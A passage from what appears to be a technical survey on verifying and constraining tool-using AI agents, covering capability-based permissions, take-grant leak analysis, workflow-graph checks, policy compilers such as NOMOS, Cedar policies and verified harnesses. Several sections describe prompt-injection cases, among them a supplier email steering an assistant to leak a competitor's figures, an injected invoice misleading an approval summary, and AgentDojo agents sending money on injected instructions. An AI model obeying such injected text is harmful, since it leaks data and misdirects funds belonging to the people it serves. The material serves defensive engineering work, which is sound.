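Even if every permission is appropriate, a program may use one on behalf of the wrong party. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* describes an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Its compiler, a program that translates other programs into machine code, collected statistics about its own use. So that the compiler could save them, the company let it write to any file in its home directory. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. The company's billing records were in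 the same directory, and one user entered the name of that file. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the debugging output replaced the billing records.

The compiler had authority from two sources. The company let it write to the home directory, and the user who ran it let it use their own files. When opening a file, the compiler could not specify which authority to use. Hardy considered having the compiler check for forbidden names, but the directory contained other sensitive files, and some users had legitimate reasons to write there. Tymshare added a command for switching between the two authorities, and soon found that some programs needed more than two.

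With capabilities, the user passes the compiler a reference to the output file instead of its name. The reference both identifies the file and gives permission to write to it. A user without access to the billing records has no such reference to pass. The compiler writes statistics using its own reference to the statistics file.

Many agent tools are deputies of this kind. Suppose a supplier emails the office assistant to ask for its latest statement but gives the path to a competitor's statement. The assistant passes the path to `read_file`, which can open the file because the harness's account has access to the folder. The assistant then emails the competitor's figures to the supplier. Both tools were permitted and worked as designed. If `read_file` accepted only references that the harness had issued for the current task, it would reject the path in the email.

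Capabilities solve less of the problem when the deputy is a language model. Hardy's solution works because a programmer wrote the compiler to use one reference for statistics and the other for debugging output. A model with references to the files of twenty suppliers chooses among them each time, and a prompt injection can influence the choice. A stronger design gives each supplier's correspondence to a separate agent that has references only to that supplier's files. An engineer can then verify before any run that no agent can open another supplier's files. However, none of these agents can answer a question that requires comparing suppliers.

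### Whether a permission can spread

When agents split up work, permissions may pass from one to another. A company may allow agents to create sub-agents, give them tools or unlock further permissions after an approval. Each rule might look harmless on its own, but together they could give permission to delete files to an agent that should never have it.

Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976), in *Protection in Operating Systems*, proved that no algorithm can determine for every system whether a right can leak. Their model uses the same kind of table as Anderson's reference monitor, in which each row is like one user's list of capabilities. A finite set of commands can change the table. Each command may check that certain rights are present and then add or remove rights, or create or destroy rows and columns. For example, one command might let the owner of a file give another user the right to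 read it. A right leaks if some sequence of commands can put it into a cell that did not contain it before.

The proof shows that such a table can imitate any Turing machine. A Turing machine moves one cell at a time along a tape, and each cell contains a symbol. The table represents each cell as a user, and each user owns the next one, which keeps the cells in order. The symbol in a cell becomes a right that the user has over itself. Another right marks the machine's current position and internal state. Each command carries out one type of move, and a command that creates a new user extends the tape when necessary. The right that represents the machine's final state leaks exactly when the machine reaches that state, so an algorithm that could always predict leaks would solve the halting problem.

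The result holds even for one fixed set of commands, if the algorithm has to work for every starting table. If commands cannot create new users or resources, the question is decidable, but an algorithm would probably need time exponential in the size of the table. The question is also decidable if every command performs just one operation. Harrison and colleagues considered that restriction unrealistic, since a user could not create a file and become its owner in a single command. Tripunitara and Li, in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, later corrected an error in the analysis of how hard this restricted case is.

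As with other undecidability results, a designer can avoid the problem by choosing a system simple enough to analyse, such as the take-grant model. Bishop and Snyder (1979), in *The Transfer of Information and Authority in a Protection System*, represent a system as a graph. Its points are subjects, which can act, and passive objects such as files. An arrow from one point to another is labelled with the rights the first has over the second. Besides read and write, these include two rights for transferring permissions. Subjects can change the graph in four ways.

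- **Take.** If X has the take right over Y, X can acquire any right that Y has.
- **Grant.** If X has the grant right over Y, X can give Y any right that X has.
- **Create.** X can create a new point and have any rights over it.
- **Remove.** X can give up rights that it has.

Lipton and Snyder proved in 1977 exactly when one point can acquire a right over another. Roughly, some point must already have the right, and a chain of take and grant arrows must connect that point to the recipient. The direction of an arrow doesn't matter if it directly connects two subjects. If the chain passes through objects, only certain patterns work, such as a series of take arrows that all point the same way. A computer can test the condition in time proportional to the size of the graph, even though subjects can create any number of new points.

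### An assistant, a sub-agent and a mailbox

Suppose the office assistant may read the salary file and has a sub-agent that searches the web. The company gives the assistant the take right over the sub-agent, which lets the assistant use any access the sub-agent obtains. Although the sub-agent has no rights over the assistant, permissions can also flow from the assistant to the sub-agent, as the following steps show.

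| Action | Right gained |
|---|---|
| The sub-agent creates a folder | The sub-agent can take from the folder and grant to it |
| The assistant takes the grant right over the folder from the sub-agent | The assistant can grant to the folder |
| The assistant grants the folder the right to read the salary file | The folder contains that right |
| The sub-agent takes the right from the folder | The sub-agent can read the salary file |

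The folder stands for anything that can hold permissions, such as a shared store of login keys. Bishop and Snyder use a similar sequence to show how much the create rule adds. The linear-time test detects the problem immediately because an arrow connects the two agents.

Now suppose the engineer removes the take right, leaving no chain of take and grant arrows between the agents. The test confirms that the sub-agent can never acquire the right to read the salary file. But the agents still need to exchange results, so the company gives both read and write access to a mailbox. The assistant can copy the contents of the salary file into the mailbox, where the sub-agent can read them without ever having the right to read the file itself.

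Bishop and Snyder call these cases de jure (by right) and de facto (in fact) acquisition. A copy is not quite equivalent to the permission, since it may be incomplete and does not reflect later changes to the file, but this hardly matters for a rule about leaks. They provide a second linear-time test that also follows read and write arrows. In the mailbox example, the chain runs from the sub-agent through the mailbox and the assistant to the salary file. Two neighbouring objects in a chain would block the transfer, because neither could act to move the information.

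Both tests assume that every subject cooperates in the transfer. Bishop and Snyder called this assumption prudent but perhaps not very realistic. It suits agents better than people, since one injected instruction may be enough to make an agent cooperate. Bishop's *Theft of Information in the Take-Grant Protection Model* also describes a test for whether a right can be stolen, meaning that it spreads although no original holder grants it. Theft requires that the thief can acquire the take right over a holder. In the first version of the example, the assistant could steal the sub-agent's permissions, but the sub-agent could get the assistant's permissions only with the assistant's help.

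The information test finds possible leaks, so it flags the mailbox even if the assistant only ever uses it to send search requests. The company can remove the mailbox and lose the use of the sub-agent, or keep the mailbox and check the messages during the run.

### Permissions that change during a run

The proof of R1 also no longer holds if someone grants a new permission. For example, a user might give the assistant `delete_file` for an afternoon to clear out old drafts. An administrator can always grant this permission, so a test that includes administrators will show that it can spread. Harrison and colleagues recommend leaving trusted parties out of the analysis. The engineer can then prove a weaker rule, that the assistant cannot delete files unless an administrator allows it.

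Tool lists from outside servers can change too. Since July, the Model Context Protocol (2026) specification has prohibited servers from varying their tool lists between connections, so an engineer who inspects the list over a test connection should see the same one as the agent. The server can still update the list afterward, or change what a tool does while keeping its name.

Revoking a permission cannot break R1, since it gives the assistant nothing new, but it is hard to make revocation effective when the assistant may already have passed the reference on. Miller and Shapiro, in *Paradigm Regained*, dispute earlier "proofs" that capability systems cannot enforce revocation. They object that those proofs considered only changes to the graph of permissions, while programs can also control access by how they behave. For example, the company can give the assistant a reference to a small forwarding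 program instead of the file store. The program passes on requests until the company switches it off, which also disables any copies of the reference. Each request depends on whether the forwarder is on at that moment, so this part of the check takes place at runtime. Revocation cannot recover a salary list that the assistant has already copied to the mailbox.

A company might also try to enforce R4, the daily limit of $1,000 per recipient, with a permission. Instead of access to its bank account, it gives the assistant a token that lets it pay the printer up to $1,000 today. Suppose the assistant pays $640 in the morning and requests another $400 in the afternoon. The token hasn't changed, so the payment service can refuse the second payment only if it has recorded the first and adds the two amounts. The check still happens at runtime, but in the payment service instead of the harness.

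The service can still be a better place to enforce the limit than a gate in one harness, because it can count payments from several agents and from runs that have ended, while the gate may count only its own run's payments. The engineer can verify beforehand that the assistant has no other way to pay. But R4 also depends on how the company issues tokens. If two departments each issue a $1,000 token for the printer on the same day, and the service keeps a separate total for each, it can approve $2,000 in payments without exceeding either limit.

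## Checking an agent's workflow graph before deployment

Permissions cannot enforce R2, the rule that a human approves every payment before the assistant makes it, because the assistant needs permission to pay and the rule concerns what has to happen first. An engineer can check such a rule in advance if the developer has fixed the order of the steps. Several frameworks for building agents, including LangGraph and Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK), let developers do this with a workflow graph. Each node is a step, such as a model call, a tool call, a request for human approval, or a router that chooses the next step. An arrow means that the second step may directly follow the first. The model still writes the text and may influence which branch a router takes, but the run can only follow the arrows. Every run is therefore a path through the graph, so an engineer can check the order of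 steps by examining the paths.

### Approval before payment

Suppose the company turns the assistant's payment work into a workflow. After the assistant reads an invoice, a router sends bills over $100 to a manager for approval and smaller ones straight to payment. *Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that can detect this breach of R2 in three steps.

1. Delete every approval node, along with the arrows into and out of it.
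2. Start at the entry, follow the remaining arrows and mark every node reached.
3. Report any marked node that makes a payment.

If the search still reaches a payment node, it has found a path without an approval, which the tool returns to the developer. Otherwise, every path from the entry to a payment passes through an approval. In the example, the search finds the path from the invoice through the router to the payment. The company can then remove the shortcut or decide that R2 should not apply to small bills. The search time grows only in proportion to the number of nodes and arrows.

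### Searching the graph and a rule together

A workflow can pass this check and still break R2, because one approval may come before several payments. In a four-node workflow, for example, the assistant reads a batch of invoices, asks a manager for approval, pays, and emails the supplier. The run then ends or continues with the next invoice. The developer meant to draw an arrow from the email back to the approval, but drew it to the payment. The workflow passes because deleting the approval node cuts the payment off from the entry, but nobody approves the second payment.

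To catch this mistake, the engineer can write R2 as an automaton, much like Schneider's for "No Send after FileRead". R2's automaton starts in the state "no approval", and an approval moves it to "approval available". A payment uses up the approval and returns the automaton to "no approval". If a payment occurs in the "no approval" state, the automaton moves to "violation" and stays there.

A program then searches the graph and the automaton together by examining pairs, each made up of a node and the automaton's state on arrival there. For each pair, it works out how the step changes the state, then follows every arrow to the next pairs. In the example, it finds this sequence.

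| Node | State on arrival | State after the step |
|---|---|---|
| Read invoices | No approval | No approval |
| Approve | No approval | Approval available |
| Pay | Approval available | No approval |
| Email | No approval | No approval |
| Pay | No approval | Violation |

The program returns the path "read, approve, pay, email, pay". The loop allows runs of any length, but four nodes and three states make only 12 pairs, so the search always finishes. If the developer redirects the faulty arrow to the approval node, the search reaches that node with "no approval", a pair it has already examined, and stops. This proves that every payment in every run has its own approval step.

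The search can also raise false alarms, because it follows combinations of arrows that no real run would take. For example, one router might skip the approval for invoices under $100, and a later router might skip the payment for the same invoices. No run pays an invoice without approval, but the search still reports a path that skips the approval and makes the payment. Xavier and colleagues did not measure how often this happens.

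Their tool accepts rules in a small language with seven forms, and an engineer has to read the definitions carefully. For example, R8 requires a receipt to follow every payment eventually, but the form that seems to suit it reports a violation only if a second payment comes before the receipt. A workflow that pays once and ends without a receipt therefore passes. To find that defect, the engineer can delete the receipt nodes and search from the payment for an exit, a dead end or a loop.

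### Tests on written examples and real projects

Agentproof translates workflows from LangGraph, CrewAI, AutoGen and Google ADK into a common type of graph, then runs six structural checks on each graph.

- The entry has a path to every exit.
- Every node that a run can reach has a path to an exit.
- Every node other than an exit has an arrow leading out.
- Every arrow out of a router has a condition.
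- The graph contains a human approval node, if the company requires one.
- Every tool node declares which tools it uses.

Xavier and colleagues tested the tool on 18 workflows of their own, with 5 to 12 nodes each. Five had structural defects. In one, an assistant drafted replies to normal-priority emails, but no arrow led from the draft to the sending step, so the replies were never sent. In another, a group of brainstorming agents took turns forever because no path led to the exit.

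Ten of the 18 workflows lacked a required human approval node. The fifth check, which produced this figure, passes if the graph contains an approval node anywhere, so some of the other eight may have paths that avoid it. Some of the ten arguably needed no approval because their tasks carried so little risk.

The team also wrote 15 rules, mostly about the order of steps, and compared the joint search with 180 randomly simulated runs. The search found the violations that appeared in the simulations and one more, a missing review of a drafted email on a path that none of the simulated runs took. The structural checks were fast, taking about 105 milliseconds on artificial graphs with 5,000 nodes.

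The team planted the benchmark's defects, so the benchmark shows that Agentproof can find such defects but not how common they are in deployed systems. Xavier and colleagues acknowledge this, and Dantas and colleagues give the evidence for fast defect detection their lowest certainty rating. The tool's language can express all 15 rules, but the same team wrote both. It is also unclear how well the tool reads other people's code. In LangGraph, it recognises approval nodes by looking for "human" in their names. It would overlook `manager_approval`, and it might count `humanize_reply`, a step that only polishes the wording, as an approval.

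Bug reports suggest that the arrangement of nodes and arrows in a workflow graph reveals only a minority of workflow bugs. In *Automated Safety Analysis for Agentic Workflows*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 861 problem reports from 13 frameworks and identified 783 bugs in workflow logic. About three quarters of these bugs depended on how individual steps behave. For example, two steps may run at the same time and one may overwrite the other's result. Their analyser, APSIS, adds labels for such behaviour to the graph.

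In a test on 135 buggy workflows and the corrected version of each, APSIS detected 84% of the bugs, compared with 50% when it used structural checks alone. Of the workflows it flagged, 91% were buggy. The frameworks' built-in validators detected none. Language models detected 77% to 88% but also flagged about half to two thirds of the corrected versions. The test included only bugs that are visible in the workflow's definition, so the 84% does not apply to agent failures in general.

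Chen and colleagues then examined more than 40 deployed open-source projects and found 36 previously unknown bugs in 21 of them. The maintainers confirmed or fixed all 36. Two are especially relevant to R2. One workflow returned its final revision without sending it to the reviewer, which a path search can detect. In another project, several runs shared a storage slot, so a human's approval could resume the wrong run. A path search would miss this bug because each run still passes through an approval node.

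### Loops that may never end

Chen and colleagues describe a research workflow that got stuck in an endless loop because a verification step always sent the work back for more analysis. A single run cost $47,000, when it should have cost less than $50.

That loop had no exit, so a path search can find it. Many agent loops have an exit, but the run takes it only when the model's output marks the work as finished. No algorithm can predict for every program whether it will stop, so an analyser can instead check for a fixed limit, such as a maximum number of turns.

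*When Agents Do Not Stop* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents IAL-Scan, a tool for finding loops without an effective limit. The tool translates code for eight frameworks into a common representation of loops, calls, stored data and limits. It then builds a graph that includes connections hidden in the framework, such as the return of a tool's result to the model, and searches it for cycles. It flags a cycle that repeats costly calls or keeps adding to stored data, unless a limit covers the entire cycle. So a cap on an inner agent's turns is not enough if an outer loop can restart that agent indefinitely.

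An exit that depends on the model's output does not count as a limit either. In one project, the code called the model again whenever the model requested another web search, and each request made the message history longer. The code ended the loop only if the model stopped requesting searches.

IAL-Scan's static search of 6,549 code repositories found 340 candidate failures. A language model then filtered out those that seemed harmless, which left 74, and human reviewers confirmed 68 of them in 47 projects. Precision was therefore 91.9%, mostly because of the filter, since only a fifth of the 340 candidates were real failures. When Hou and colleagues repeated the analysis, the static search found the same 340 candidates each time, but the filter was inconsistent, keeping 68, 64 and 60 of the confirmed failures. They also found seven failures that IAL-Scan had missed when they reviewed alerts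 from two other methods.

The tool therefore gives warnings but does not prove that a workflow will end. A flagged loop may always end in practice, and a project without warnings may still contain an endless loop. A company can still refuse to deploy a flagged workflow until its developer adds a limit.

To prove that a run ends, developers have to build the limits into the workflow. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Bounded Loops*, give each step a maximum number of attempts. If a later step fails, it may send work back to an earlier one for repair, which restores the attempts of the steps that have to run again. With a separate repair budget for each step, two steps could send work back to each other forever. The proof therefore requires a single budget of R repairs for the whole workflow. If step v may make m_v attempts each time, the total number of attempts is at most

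(R + 1) × Σ m_v.

A workflow with three steps, three attempts per step and a budget of two repairs can make at most 3 × 9 = 27 attempts. The company can calculate this before the run, but the harness still has to count the attempts and stop at the limit. Bhardwaj and colleagues found six cases in their own work where they had declared a limit but nothing enforced it.

### What a graph check leaves open

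The original office assistant has no fixed workflow, so its graph has a central model node with arrows to and from every tool. A check of R3, which forbids email after the assistant has read a confidential file, will always find a path from `read_file` to `send_email`, because the graph does not show which files are confidential. Removing every such path would stop the assistant from emailing anyone after reading any file. A gate can enforce R3 with less disruption.

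R2 is easier to prove for such an agent. The developer can put an approval node on the only route to the payment tool and leave the model free to use the other tools in any order.

Many agents have no fixed order of steps. *From Agent Loops to Structured Graphs* (2026) surveyed 70 open-source projects, and according to Bhardwaj and colleagues, 42 used some form of unstructured agent loop.

Some agents create or change a workflow during the run. The check done before deployment does not cover the new graph, but software can check the new graph before the agent continues. In *Provable Coordination for LLM Agents via Message Sequence Charts* (2026), a language model plans a workflow, and a static validator must accept the plan before the system executes it.

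Runs already in progress need separate attention. Chen and colleagues found a project that could resume a saved run in a graph with a different shape. Suppose the old graph prepares a payment and then asks for approval, while the new one asks for approval first. Both pass the check for R2. But a run saved just after the preparation step in the old graph and resumed at the same point in the new one goes straight to payment without approval.

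A graph check also cannot guarantee what the model writes within a step. *Lean4Agent* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) verifies workflows using Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. It can prove that, whatever the model writes, every step is reachable and an earlier step supplies the data it needs. Its proofs about the content of that data assume that each model step meets its specification.

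For R2, the check guarantees that the workflow requests approval, but not that the person grants it. If the developer accidentally connects the "rejected" branch to the payment node, every path to the payment still passes through the approval node. Agentproof's static search does not detect this error because it treats every visit to an approval node as the same event, regardless of the decision.

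Even a genuine approval may be uninformed. If the model writes the summary the manager reads, a prompt injection in the invoice could make the model describe a $640 payment to the printer while requesting a transfer to someone else's account. The harness can show the manager the actual amount and account number and ensure that the payment uses them, but it cannot make the manager compare the account number with the one on file.

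## Checking the rules and the enforcement software before they are used

R3 and R4 depend on what the assistant has already done, so a gate has to enforce them during the run. But the rules and the software that applies them exist before the assistant starts, so the company can check both in advance. The gate applies each rule as written, including any mistakes in it.

### Turning a written policy into rules

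Most companies write their policies in ordinary language, and someone has to translate them into rules that a gate can apply. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) presents a compiler that translates the policy with a language model and then looks for errors in the result. The model reads each clause of the policy and proposes rules. Each rule names some tools and a condition from a fixed list, such as "the user has confirmed", and blocks the tools either while the condition holds or until it holds. Ordinary software then compares each proposed rule with the tool descriptions.

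One test policy required a retailer's customer service agent to authenticate the user at the beginning of the conversation. The model translated this into a rule that blocked every tool until the user was authenticated. But the agent can authenticate users only with two of those tools, which look up a customer by email address or by name and zip code. An agent under this rule could never authenticate anyone, so it could never use any tool.

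The compiler finds such deadlocks using a hand-written table of the tools that can satisfy each condition. If a rule blocks a tool that can satisfy the rule's own condition, the compiler removes that tool from the rule. The repaired retail rule always allows the two lookup tools and blocks the others until the agent has identified the user. The remaining checks are just as simple, and together they found five kinds of defect.

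| Defect | Airline candidates | Retail candidates |
|---|---|---|
| The rule blocks the tools that satisfy its condition | 0 | 4 |
| No available tool can satisfy the condition | 5 | 0 |
| The condition depends on an argument that the tool does not have | 8 | 1 |
| A rule about user confirmation covers tools that only read data | 5 | 0 |
| The rule covers all tools, with no way to narrow it down | 11 | 2 |

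These defects affected 29 of 79 airline candidates (36.7%) and 7 of 53 retail candidates (13.2%). The compiler repaired some and rejected the rest. It also merged duplicates and dropped candidates that the model had proposed in only one or two of five attempts, which left 10 airline rules and 5 retail rules. When Yu and colleagues turned off all the checks in a separate experiment, 8 of 14 airline rules and 3 of 5 retail rules could not work. A larger commercial model made some of the same errors. One of its rules would have blocked all 14 tools in the airline system because it required authentication, and the system has no authentication tool.

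The compiler examines rules one at a time, so it can miss a deadlock between two of them. Suppose one rule prevents the office assistant from opening the supplier directory until a manager has approved the payment, and another prevents it from requesting approval until it has opened the directory. Each rule works alone, but together they block every payment. Yu and colleagues wrote a pair of rules with this defect, and their software accepted both.

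A rule can also fit its tools and still be wrong. A telecoms policy required the agent to check that a bill was overdue before sending a payment request. The model produced nearly the opposite rule, which blocked payment requests while a bill was overdue. To catch such errors, Yu and colleagues apply the rules to records of earlier runs that had no gate. A rule that would have blocked almost every call in successful runs is probably wrong. The faulty telecoms rule would have blocked 47 of 49 payment requests in runs where the agent had completed its task.

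### How the compiled rules performed

Yu and colleagues tested the rules on τ²-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service conversations with written policies. They used a separate set of hand-written rules to count violations among the calls that changed data. In the airline tasks, the gate reduced the share of violating calls from 66.3% (234 of 353) to 2.6% (3 of 116). In the retail tasks, the share fell from 30.8% (188 of 611) to 6.9% (40 of 582). Just over half of the remaining retail violations concerned two clauses that the compiler had not turned into rules.

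The airline agent completed 47.6% of its tasks with the gate and 39.2% without it, even though the gate refused 226 attempted changes and the agent made only a third as many changes as it did without the gate. This suggests that the gate did not achieve the figures above just by preventing the agent from doing much. The difference in completion could be chance, but it was statistically significant when the team required success in two, three or four repeated attempts. An improvement is plausible because a forbidden change, such as cancelling a ticket against policy, also makes the task fail. Retail performance did not change significantly.

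The team also used AgentDojo, a benchmark of prompt injection attacks on tool-using agents. The table shows how often attacks succeeded and how often the agent completed legitimate tasks when there was no attack.

| Tasks | Attack success without gate | Attack success with gate | Legitimate tasks completed without gate | Legitimate tasks completed with gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 46.5% | 0.0% | 79.2% | 70.8% |
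| Slack (workplace chat) | 70.5% | 0.0% | 90.5% | 14.3% |
| Travel | 10.0% | 3.6% | 75.0% | 70.0% |
| Workspace (email, calendar, files) | 7.3% | 0.0% | 87.5% | 65.0% |

The losses in banking and travel are small enough to be due to chance, but the gate made the Slack agent nearly useless. The gate's main rule forbids the agent from acting on a target the user has not named, such as an unknown recipient or web address. This stops most injected instructions, but many legitimate Slack tasks require the agent to find a person or channel by reading messages. The same problem arises when a user asks the agent to pay a bill and the account number appears only in the bill. The office assistant's payment to the printer would fail unless the printer's account were already in the payment history.

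One static check accounts for much of the protection in Slack and much of the drop in legitimate tasks completed. An earlier version of the rule looked for an argument called `recipient`, which Slack's tools for posting messages and adding members do not have. The rule therefore never blocked those tools, and 15 of 105 attacks succeeded. The compiler now detects the missing argument and substitutes a broader condition that covers any kind of target. This stopped all 15 attacks but reduced the share of legitimate tasks completed from 57.1% to 14.3%.

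The AgentDojo results are weaker evidence than the τ²-bench results because AgentDojo, unlike τ²-bench, does not supply its own policies. Yu and colleagues wrote the AgentDojo policies themselves, and some clauses for Slack, travel and workspace name the things the attacks target. They also revised the banking policy after an earlier version interfered with legitimate tasks.

### Whether a rule can ever take effect

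A rule that never blocks anything, like the early Slack rule, is harder for users to notice than one that blocks everything, so a company would like to know in advance whether each rule can ever take effect. Ray proved that no algorithm can determine this for every rule if rules may use two counters that they can raise, lower and test for zero.

A rule can use such counters to do arithmetic. For example, it can double a number by repeatedly subtracting one from counter A and adding two to counter B until A is zero. If A starts at 3 and B at 0, the pair goes from (3, 0) to (2, 2), (1, 4) and finally (0, 6). Similar loops can multiply and divide by other numbers, which is enough to imitate any computer program because a single large number can encode the program's whole memory. The rule in Ray's proof carries out one instruction of a program each time the agent acts and reports a violation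 if the program stops, so predicting violations would mean solving the halting problem.

A gate can still enforce the rule, since it only has to update the counters after each action.

R4 needs counters too, but they only go up. To find out whether R4 can ever block a payment, an analyser can treat all totals above the $1,000 limit as one value, because none of them can fall below the limit again. In whole dollars, it needs only 1,002 values (0 to 1,000 and "more than 1,000"). If totals could fall, it would have to keep the higher values apart, because a few refunds might bring $1,001 back under the limit but not $5,000.

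The analyser can also ignore all recipients but one, because if a run breaks the limit for the printer, the payments to the printer alone would break it too. The rule can start a new counter for each recipient each day, so the daily reset doesn't require a counter to go down.

Ray generalises this to a restricted rule language. Counters may only go up, and a rule may compare them with fixed numbers but not with one another. The last restriction is necessary because comparing "total paid" with "total refunded" in effect uses a counter that can go down. The language covers spending caps, rate limits, authentication before access and a ban on sending after the user revokes permission. R3 has the same form as this ban, if the harness can identify confidential files.

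For this language, deciding whether a rule can take effect is in PSPACE, so an algorithm can do it with memory that grows at most polynomially with the length of the rules, though it may need exponential time. If the company changed R4 to subtract refunds, the new rule would fall outside this language and this guarantee would no longer apply to it.

### Analysing Cedar policies

Cedar, the policy language that AWS uses for agents, is easier to analyse because it has no loops and no memory of earlier requests. AWS has offered it to customers as part of its AgentCore platform since March (AWS, *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available*, 2026). Each policy permits or forbids certain tool calls, depending on who is asking and the call's arguments. A gateway between the agent and its tools denies any call that no policy permits, and a "forbid" overrides a "permit".

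AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* describes how software translates the policies into logical formulas and determines whether any possible request could satisfy them. In one example, a policy permits refunds only if the customer's tier is "Gold" and "Platinum". The policy's author meant "or", but as written the policy can never permit a refund because no customer has two tiers. Another policy permits discounts on orders of at least 100 items or fewer than 100 items, which includes every order.

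The analysis also finds conflicts between policies. Suppose one policy permits refunds below $100 for gold customers and another forbids refunds below $500 for gold and platinum customers. Each is reasonable alone, but the second cancels the first. If the software finds an error like this when a developer tries to attach policies to the gateway, the attempt fails and returns an explanation.

Developers can also describe a rule in English and have a language model write the policy. AgentCore compares the policy with the tool descriptions to confirm that the tools and arguments exist, then runs the logical analysis. Any errors go back to the model for correction. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) applies a similar loop to an agent's complete instructions.

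The analysis holds for every possible request, provided that the translation into formulas and the software that solves them are correct. It covers only the decision on each request, so the company still has to ensure that every tool call goes through the gateway and that the information in the request is accurate. In AWS's examples, the customer's tier comes from a login token, which the model cannot alter, but the model supplies the order quantity. A policy can limit that quantity but cannot check that it matches what the customer ordered.

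Cedar's simplicity also limits which rules it can express. As InfoQ (2026) points out, Cedar can restrict a single action but not a sequence. It can forbid the assistant from calling `delete_file` or from making a single payment above $1,000, but cannot express R3 or R4. In August, AWS introduced Dogwood, an extension of Cedar whose rules can refer to earlier calls in the same session. According to AWS's *Temporal policies*, a company can run these rules in a mode that only logs decisions, and so find some mistakes before the rules block anything.

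### Proofs about the enforcement software

A correct rule offers little protection if the software that applies it has a bug. In *Containment Verification*, Moon and Varshney (2026) therefore verify the harness. They use Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker, to verify PocketFlow, a small framework for building agents.

Like Metere's analysis of skills, their proof allows the language model to return any action of a type the framework defines. It covers three rules: the agent may read files only inside its workspace folder, may call only tools on an approved list, and must stop after a set number of steps. The proof has three parts.

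1. An abstract model of the harness obeys the rules, whatever actions the language model returns.
2. The detailed model of PocketFlow starts in a state that matches the abstract model's starting state.
3. Whenever the two are in matching states, every step of the detailed model corresponds to a step of the abstract one and leads to matching states again.

By induction, the detailed model obeys the rules in runs of any length. Dafny then compiles the verified code into Python, the language the agent runs in.

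The guarantee holds only if the agent cannot affect the outside world except through the verified code. It does not cover what the approved tools do, such as the commands that a general shell runs. The company also has to trust Dafny's proof checker and compiler, the small piece of code that converts the model's text into typed actions, and everything underneath, including Python and the operating system. Moon and Varshney recommend adding a sandbox to limit the damage if one of these fails.

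A second problem arose because the team used language models to write the formal specifications and proofs. The models started from a template with fields for certain effects, such as the files an agent has read. One test workflow had effects that did not match these fields. In some runs, the model left a field empty, which made the safety statement about its contents trivially true, just as "every recorded payment is below $1,000" is true of software that never records a payment. Dafny accepted the proof, and the specification passed three other quality checks, including one designed to detect trivial specifications.

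*VeriGuard* (Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues, 2025) verifies a smaller component, the function that decides whether to allow an action. A language model writes this function in Python, together with a contract that states what must be true before the function runs and what the function guarantees afterwards. A program verifier called Nagini then tries to prove that the function fulfils the contract. If the proof fails, the language model receives the error and tries again, up to a fixed number of attempts.

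For R4, such a function might take the recipient, the payment amount and the total already paid that day. Its contract would require it to approve a payment only if the new total is at most $1,000. Nagini could prove this for all possible amounts. During the run, however, VeriGuard uses a language model to extract the function's arguments from the agent's data. If the model extracts $64 for a payment of $640, the function will approve the payment based on the wrong number, and the proof will still be valid. The harness could avoid this particular error by copying the amount directly from the tool call.

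Miculicich and colleagues tested VeriGuard on a benchmark with four kinds of attack. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the agent's model, VeriGuard reduced the average attack success rate from 51.9% to zero. A simpler defence, which used a language model to check directly whether each action complied with the policy, also reduced it to zero. But the agent completed 63.3% of its tasks with VeriGuard, compared with 40.2% with the simpler defence. When the team added VeriGuard's components one by one, the attack success rate reached zero before they added formal verification. The experiment therefore gives little evidence of how much the proofs contribute to security.

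In another test, which covered what different users may do on websites, 5% to 9% of the actions that VeriGuard blocked should have been allowed. A proof cannot prevent such errors if they come from the contract or the extracted arguments.

### The gap between a formal rule and its intent

All these proofs and analyses start from a formal rule. They cannot show that the rule expresses what its author meant, because that intention is not written in a formal language.

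One of the airline rules in NOMOS passed every static check but blocked legitimate cabin upgrades. Under the policy, customers cannot modify basic economy flights, and the compiler produced a rule that blocks the tool for changing flights on such bookings. But customers also need this tool to upgrade their cabin, which the policy allows even for basic economy. The hand-written rules that the team used to count violations contained the same mistake, so comparing the two sets could not reveal it. The team found it by having another language model review blocked calls against the full policy, and then checking the disputed cases.

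Sometimes the policy itself is ambiguous. The airline policy requires the customer to confirm changes, but if the agent announces three changes and the customer says "yes", it is unclear whether that counts as one confirmation or three. Yu and colleagues require a separate confirmation for each change, which gives the violation rate of 66.3% without the gate. If one "yes" covers every change the agent has announced, the rate is 36.8%. R2 has the same ambiguity, since a manager who approves a batch of invoices may believe the approval covers every payment in the batch. The company has to decide what the rule means before an engineer can verify it.

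A rule can also be clear and correctly enforced but still too weak. The banking policy in the AgentDojo tests allowed payments to anyone in the user's transaction history. In 11 of 140 attacks on an agent using the model Llama 3.3 70B, the agent responded to injected instructions by sending such people money, $41,250 in total, that the user had not asked it to send. The gate allowed these payments because they complied with the policy. The benchmark did not count these as successful attacks because the attacker received nothing.

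Language models may widen the gap when they translate policies, because a translation can be valid in the formal language but have a different meaning from the original. Dantas and colleagues cite a benchmark in which only 24.8% to 34.2% of translations into PDDL, a formal language for planning problems, preserved the original meaning. This is only one benchmark, and the figure may be higher for simpler languages such as Cedar.

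People often find it easier to judge specific cases than formulas. AWS gives the example of a policy that permits bulk discounts except on limited-edition products. A developer changes the exception so that it applies only to limited-edition orders of more than 200 items. An order of 73 limited-edition items now gets a discount that the old policy refused, even though the extra condition seems to make the policy stricter. Cedar's analysis shows that the new policy is more permissive, and the developer can decide whether that was intended. VeriGuard instead asks the user about ambiguities before it writes the final rule. If no user is available, it chooses the most plausible interpretation without confirmation.

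Schneider's warning that "Send" has to include every way of sending also applies after a rule is in use. Suppose the company enforces R3 by blocking `send_email` after the assistant has read a confidential file, and later adds a calendar tool. The assistant could put salary figures in a meeting description and invite an outsider. Many calendar services deliver invitations by email, so this would break R3, but the gate would allow it. The company therefore has to review what counts as sending whenever it adds or changes a tool.

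## Checking code the agent writes before it is executed

Once an agent submits a script, a static check can cover all of it before the first line runs, although the company cannot inspect the script before deployment. Suppose the office assistant writes a script that pays a folder of invoices, looks up a manager in the confidential salary file, and emails the manager a summary. A gate that enforces R3 would block the email, but only after the script had paid the invoices. A static check could reject the whole script before it pays anyone. It would also find an email that the script sends only if a payment fails, even though most runs would never reach that step.

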